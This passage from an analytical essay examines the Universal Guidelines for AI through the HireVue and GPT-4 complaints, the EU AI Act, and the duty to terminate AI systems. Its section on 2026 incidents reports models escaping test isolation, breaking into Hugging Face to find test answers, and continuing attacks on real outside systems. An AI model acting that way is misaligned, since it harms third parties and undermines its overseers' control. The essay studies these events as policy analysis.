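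The October draft required a fourth quality, replicability, which the drafters dropped without explanation. The term usually means that someone else can repeat a procedure and get the same result. Reliability is similar, but a company can test it in private. For outsiders to replicate its results, the company would have to share its model and enough data to run it. Dropping the requirement therefore removed a possible way to have the system checked independently.

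EPIC nevertheless told the FTC that HireVue's results were "biased, unprovable, and not replicable". It did not present this as a breach of the Guidelines, and in that part of the complaint it alleged only that HireVue had failed to ensure accuracy, reliability and validity. Parker told SHRM that the company could publish its algorithms, but that doing so would not help because the models are not interchangeable. This is a poor reason to withhold a model from an individual applicant, who needs to check only the one that scored them.

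### Where the data came from

The explanatory memorandum says only that the data quality principle (principle 7) "follows from the preceding obligation". Bad data often make decisions inaccurate, but principle 7 also covers a problem that accuracy tests can miss. If managers have always given men better reviews, a model trained on those reviews may predict the next round accurately because it has learned the managers' bias.

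In its 2018 comments, EPIC gave the example of a recruiting tool at Amazon. The company had trained the tool on data about successful past employees, most of them men, and it picked out factors that predicted success for male applicants. EPIC concluded that institutions need to understand the social and political history of their data as well as how it was collected.

Principle 7 requires institutions to establish the provenance of data and to assure its quality and relevance. In HireVue's case, provenance would mean a record of whose interviews and job reviews went into each model, and how the employer chose its "top performers". Quality would include whether the software transcribed an accented answer correctly. Relevance would exclude data on facial expressions, such as a raised eyebrow, unless they had some bearing on the work. The principle refers to data "input into algorithms", which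 could mean an applicant's own recording, but EPIC read it to include the data used to build and refine a model. That reading is much more useful, because an applicant can do nothing about a fault in the training data.

EPIC did not allege a breach of principle 7, although its argument about top performers fits that principle at least as well as principle 4. EPIC may have lacked the evidence, since it is hard for an outsider to show that data are poor without seeing them.

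In the October draft, The Public Voice also proposed that anyone who reused data "collected for AI processing" should keep to the purpose for which the institution first collected them. The final text omits this limit. The omission is surprising because the limit is a standard rule of data protection law, and the text draws heavily on that law. Under the final text, a company that recorded an interview for one vacancy could use the video to develop an unrelated product, provided that the video was of good quality, relevant and of known origin. The draft would have ruled this out, but it would not have protected old personnel files that nobody had collected with AI in mind.

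### The argument before the FTC

EPIC accused HireVue of deceptive and unfair practices. The deception claim concerned HireVue's statement that it did not use facial recognition technology, and did not depend on any AI principles. HireVue meant that it did not identify people, but EPIC pointed out that the FTC's definition of facial recognition technology includes technology that analyses a face to predict expression or emotion.

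The unfairness claim required more, because EPIC had to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. It argued that applicants lost privacy and job opportunities and could not opt out of a system used by hundreds of major employers. Parker later told Wired that some employers did allow applicants to opt out. EPIC also described applicants as people seeking to "contract" with companies, probably because the FTC Act protects consumers and job seekers are not obviously consumers.

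EPIC called the OECD AI Principles, which the organisation's members adopted in 2019, "established public policies" under the FTC Act, but described the Guidelines only as "recommended standards". The distinction was sensible because the United States had endorsed the OECD principles, whereas the Guidelines had only private signatories. CAIDP abandoned it in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, which called the Guidelines "established public policies". Under either label, the principles could serve only as supporting evidence, and EPIC still had to prove the injury.

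The 2019 OECD text, which EPIC quotes at length, resembles the Guidelines in places:

| Subject | Guidelines | OECD AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human determination | A right to "a final determination made by a person" | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context |
| Explanation | "the factors, the logic, and techniques" | "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the factors and logic |
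| Output covered | A decision | A "prediction, recommendation or decision" |
| Challenge | No express right | People whom a system adversely affects can challenge the outcome |

For a rejected applicant, the OECD wording is better on three of the four points. It requires an explanation that an ordinary person can follow, it lets the applicant challenge the result, and it covers recommendations, so HireVue could not avoid the requirements by replying that employers make the decisions. The Guidelines are stronger on human determination, at least if the memorandum's narrow interpretation is set aside, because the OECD requires only a capacity for human determination that suits the context.

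The shared vocabulary does not prove that the OECD borrowed from the Guidelines. The GDPR already gave people information about the "logic" of automated decisions, and the Guidelines trace principle 1 to existing privacy laws. "Human determination" is a more distinctive phrase, but both texts could have taken it from earlier discussions.

### What became of the complaint

An FTC spokeswoman confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the agency had received the complaint and declined to say more. EPIC's page on the case records no decision, and the FTC does not appear to have taken any public action against HireVue. No authority has therefore ruled on whether the company breached the FTC Act or fell short of the Guidelines. HireVue denied doing anything illegal.

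On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. SHRM dates the change to March 2020, four months after the complaint. HireVue presented the change as a result of its own research, but Parker told Wired that the feature "wasn't worth the concern" and acknowledged that public outcry had played a part. EPIC contributed to that outcry, but its separate effect is hard to judge because the Post had published critical reporting before the complaint. EPIC (2021) objected that HireVue would still analyse applicants' speech, intonation and behaviour.

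HireVue announced the change together with an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, the firm of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The firm concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit covered one representative use, hiring people early in their careers, and the firm said it was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms.

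The audit's detailed findings are more informative than its verdict. The auditors recommended that HireVue investigate possible bias against different accents. According to Kahn, they also found that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the system had difficulty scoring and disproportionately sent to human reviewers. A comparison of final pass rates could have missed this. Principle 4, which describes outcomes as insufficient, was written with this sort of finding in mind.

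### Newer law on automated hiring

Legislators have done more than the FTC did. Illinois enacted the first US law on AI video interviews in August 2019, before EPIC complained. Since January 2020, the law has required employers to explain to applicants how such a system works and to get their consent. HireVue said it supported the law.

Lawyers are also trying to use an older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on credit and background reports. *AI Job Screening, Interview & Hiring Lawsuits*, a ClassAction.org page seeking possible claimants, names HireVue and Workday among the companies that attorneys are investigating. Their theory is that some AI screening services supply consumer reports on applicants without following the Act. The investigation is not yet a case, but if a court accepted the theory, applicants could see the information held on them and dispute errors. Those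 rights would be close to principles 1 and 7, but legally binding.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to turning principles 4 to 7 into law for hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists recruitment software as a high-risk use and emotion recognition in workplaces as a practice banned since February 2025. HireVue's old software assessed how excited an applicant seemed about a task, which would come close to breaking that ban if a job interview counts as part of the workplace.

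The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Until December 2027, an applicant rejected by software in the EU can use data protection and discrimination law, but not the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

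## General-purpose AI models: public safety, cybersecurity and termination

Principles 8, 9 and 12, on physical danger, cyberattacks and loss of control, matter more for general-purpose AI models than for scoring systems built for one purpose, such as credit scores and interview assessments. "General-purpose" is the regulators' term for models like GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 could draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and customers decided which of these to use it for.

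### CAIDP's complaint about GPT-4

On 30 March 2023 CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, calling GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". It wanted the FTC to:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT models;
- require independent assessments before any future release and throughout a model's life;
- make OpenAI comply with the FTC's existing guidance on AI before deploying anything further;
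- set up a public channel for reporting incidents;
- begin writing baseline standards for generative AI products.

CAIDP quoted principles 1, 4, 5, 6 and 12 as part of the "established public policies" it wanted the FTC to consider. It did not show how OpenAI had breached each one, and they do not all apply equally well to GPT-4. Principles 1 and 6 concern decisions, which GPT-4 does not make on its own. OpenAI's usage policy, which CAIDP quoted, prohibited customers from using its models to automatically determine eligibility for credit or employment. CAIDP replied that a company cannot disclaim responsibility for foreseeable misuse by publishing a policy against it.

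Principle 5 fits better. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4 and published a long list of its risks. It had also hired forecasters to study whether the release would push competitors to move faster and cut corners on safety. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger. CAIDP objected that no independent party had assessed the model, but principle 5 does not require independent assessment. CAIDP could have relied more on the memorandum's rule that a project with substantial risks should not go ahead.

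Principle 12 fits the complaint least well. CAIDP did not allege that OpenAI had lost control of GPT-4, and it asked for a halt to further deployment, not a shutdown. CAIDP probably cited the principle to warn about later models. In a letter shortly before the complaint, CAIDP (2023) urged the FTC to "hit the pause button" so that society could assert itself over these technologies "before we lose control".

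The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI that July. According to *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of press reports, the agency sent OpenAI a formal demand for information on 13 July. The demand covered privacy, data security and "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". CAIDP, which had filed a supplement to its complaint three days earlier, described this as the investigation it had requested. But CAIDP had also complained that the FTC never acknowledged the original filing, so the filing's influence is uncertain. In November 2023 CAIDP filed a second supplement, urging the FTC to move forward.

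The FTC does not appear to have announced any outcome. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed a new investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October.

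### Public safety and physical devices

Principle 8 requires institutions to assess the public safety risks of deploying AI systems "that direct or control physical devices, and implement safety controls". The Public Voice's October draft did not include the duty to implement controls. Under that wording, a carmaker could have complied by studying and recording the dangers of an autonomous vehicle without reducing them. The memorandum slightly weakens the new duty by qualifying precautionary measures with "as appropriate".

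CAIDP gave public safety its own section in the complaint but did not cite principle 8 there. The section quotes OpenAI's warning that more powerful models may develop risky abilities that nobody planned, such as making long-term plans and acquiring power and resources. It also notes that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had just dismissed its AI ethics team. CAIDP may have left the principle out because none of this involves a physical device.

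A language model that only writes text does not direct or control a device. If it explains how to build a weapon and someone builds one, the danger is physical, but a person carried out the physical steps. One could argue that every model controls the computer it runs on, but then the reference to devices would not exclude any model.

Principle 8 clearly covers a model that someone has connected to a machine. This was a marginal case in March 2023, when OpenAI had just announced add-ons that let its models book flights or order food. It is less marginal now. In 2026 Anthropic began previewing a shared specification for AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools) that operate devices in laboratories and factories. A general-purpose model can therefore come under the principle because a customer has attached it to a robot arm, but the text does not specify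 whether the developer or the customer must assess the risk.

In its 2018 comments to the NSF, EPIC restated the public safety obligation without mentioning devices, and said that systems for credit and employment decisions also raise public safety questions. That reading would cover GPT-4. It is the better rule, since a danger is no less serious when it comes through text, but the other signatories did not endorse it. Principle 5 is again the firmer basis for covering GPT-4. In the memorandum, The Public Voice gives public safety and cybersecurity risks as examples of the substantial risks that should stop a project, and the words "such as" leave room for dangers that involve no device.

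### Securing a system and restraining it

Principle 9, which did not change after the draft, reads in full that institutions "must secure AI systems against cybersecurity threats". The drafters derived it from principle 8, reasoning that hostile actors may target even a well-designed system. This reasoning works well for a car, which a hacker can make as dangerous as faulty brakes can. It applies less well to a credit agency, where a break-in exposes people's files without physically endangering anyone. The principle still covers the credit agency because it is not limited to physical devices.

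The Cybersecurity Obligation covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks that come from them. This omission matters a great deal for models that can write working code, though it hardly mattered for the systems the drafters had in mind, such as scoring models, which cannot break into other systems.

Most of the cybersecurity section of CAIDP's complaint concerns the use of AI to commit crimes, which principle 9 does not cover. It cites a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that ChatGPT would help criminals commit fraud faster and more convincingly. It also cites a security firm's finding that people with little or no coding experience were already using ChatGPT to write malicious software. Both problems would remain even if OpenAI protected GPT-4 perfectly against intruders. The complaint's best example for principle 9 is in its privacy section, which describes a researcher's method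 for taking over another person's ChatGPT account and reading their chat history. CAIDP did not cite principle 9 in either section.

A broad reading might treat misuse as a threat to the AI system, because a criminal who uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards has in a sense defeated its security. That reading would cover some misuse, but not an attack that a model carries out without any criminal involved.

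### When an institution must shut a system down

The October draft required an institution to terminate an AI system "if it will lose control of the system". The final text requires termination "if human control of the system is no longer possible", which changes both when the duty applies and whose control counts.

The draft relied on a forecast that the institution would lose control. It would have applied while the institution could still act, but forecasts are uncertain, and an institution could always say it expected to keep control. The final version applies once control has been lost, which is easier to verify but comes later.

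The second change has odder results. Suppose thieves copy a company's model and lock the company out of its own servers. The draft would require the company to terminate the system, if it still could, because the company has lost control. The final text would not, because the thieves are humans and they control the system. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download also gives up its own control. The draft would arguably have forbidden this, but the final text allows it as long as the people who download the model can control their copies.

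If the duty to terminate an AI system arises only when human control is truly impossible, then it arises only when nobody can carry it out, because anyone who can still shut the system down has some control over it.

Principle 12 can be read as distinguishing between directing a system and stopping it. On this reading, when people can no longer direct a system, they must use whatever means they still have to stop it. For example, a railway can cut the power to a runaway train that no longer responds to its driver.

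That in turn implies an earlier duty to keep such a means available, since an institution that disables its own off switch cannot meet its obligation. The memorandum supports this reading by presuming that systems must remain within human control and by naming people's continued control over the systems they create as a core purpose of the Guidelines. But principle 12 states only the duty to terminate. It does not mention building a shutdown mechanism, testing it or keeping staff ready to use it.

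In 2018, EPIC told the NSF that the termination principle covers decision-making and decision-support systems as well as autonomous ones, and applied it to hiring systems that an assessment had found to be "unfair, invalid, or discriminatory". An employer can switch off a biased hiring tool at any time, so EPIC had in effect replaced loss of control with an adverse assessment as the trigger for termination. There is a good case for a duty to withdraw defective systems, and such a duty would have covered Amazon's recruiting tool, but it belongs with principles 4 to 6.

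The text also leaves four things open:

- What control means. It could be the power to stop a system, to direct it, or to know what it is doing.
- Who judges that control is gone. This is presumably the institution, which has a commercial reason to conclude that it isn't.
- How much proof is necessary. Waiting for certainty could defeat the purpose, while acting on every suspicion would make some systems unusable.
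- What happens to an institution that does not comply.

US practice offers a partial model for termination. CAIDP lists two FTC settlements, in 2021 and 2022, that required companies to delete algorithms they had built from people's data. The FTC can therefore obtain something close to termination, but in these cases it acted because of how the companies had handled the data, not because anyone had lost control of the algorithms.

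### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, entered parts of OpenAI's research network, and searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to the test.

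OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published on 26 August, shows that the company was slow to realise what was happening. One team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, but OpenAI only started stopping the tests on 19 July, when a security alert prompted it to act.

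The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left an internet connection open, so the models had not broken out of the test environment, although they had been told there was no connection.

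Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). This reasonably explains how the attacks began, but it is less convincing for one of the three models, which continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The most recent model stopped when it recognised this. OpenAI judged its own incident more harshly, calling it a "warning shot" and describing its models' behaviour as misaligned.

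Principle 8 does not cover these incidents, at least on an ordinary reading, because the models directed no physical devices. It also concerns risks from deployment, and the main model in OpenAI's case was an internal prototype. Principle 9 fits these incidents awkwardly. OpenAI's models compromised its own infrastructure, but the drafters were thinking of hostile outsiders. In the Hugging Face break-in, the principle applies more readily to the victim, which had to secure any AI systems it ran, than to the company whose models attacked it.

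Principle 12 is the closest match, partly because it covers any system that an institution has "established", even one it never released. It is less clear whether human control was lost in the sense the principle requires. For 11 days, from 8 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents did things that nobody had authorised, but OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any of those days, and did so once it understood the problem. On a literal reading, human control was always possible, so the duty to terminate the system never arose.

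Under that reading, an institution could benefit from not knowing what its system is doing. Staff who do not know this cannot direct the system, even if the off switch works. It would be better to say that OpenAI lost control and later regained it. The words "no longer possible" suggest a permanent loss, but while a loss of control lasts, nobody can be sure that it will end. If a temporary loss did not count, an institution could always wait to see whether control came back. The principle is more useful if the duty begins once people cannot direct a system, and they use shutdown to regain control.

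A partial loss of control leaves unclear what the institution must terminate. OpenAI stopped the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It did not report withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved. There is a fair argument for not withdrawing it, because OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal setup. If the "system" is a model together with its safeguards, ending the unsafe tests could be enough. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem, and did not report withdrawing any of its three models.

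Pausing a system may also fall short of terminating it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A pause protects people as well as termination does while it lasts, but restarting the system is risky, as OpenAI discovered when it resumed its tests in July after fixing only some of the faults.

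OpenAI has since written rules that address two of the gaps in principle 12 by specifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is right when delay is dangerous. But these are OpenAI's own rules, so it can change them.

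### Powers to stop and duties to stop

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which is very close to the presumption behind principle 12.

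As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The main legal obstacle is that the Act, unlike the Guidelines, exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks.

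Article 14, the AI Act's best-known provision on stopping a system, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. Principle 12 only implies this earlier duty to build systems that can be stopped. But Article 14 does not say when anyone must press the button, so it gives people the power to stop a system but no duty to terminate it. It also applies only to high-risk systems, which would not normally include a research prototype.

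The OECD added a similar provision when it revised its AI Principles in May 2024. The 2019 version already called for systems to be robust, secure and safe, and the revision adds mechanisms, as appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This trigger is much easier to apply than the one in principle 12 because nobody has to prove that control is gone. OpenAI's agents would have met it in May, when a team first saw them on the internet without permission. But the OECD also asks only that decommissioning be possible, and its recommendation is not binding.

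Other parts of the AI Act come closer to a duty. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Both provisions depend on a legal breach or a serious risk, not on loss of control as such. Withdrawing a model from the market would also not necessarily stop a company from running it internally, as OpenAI was doing with its prototype in July.
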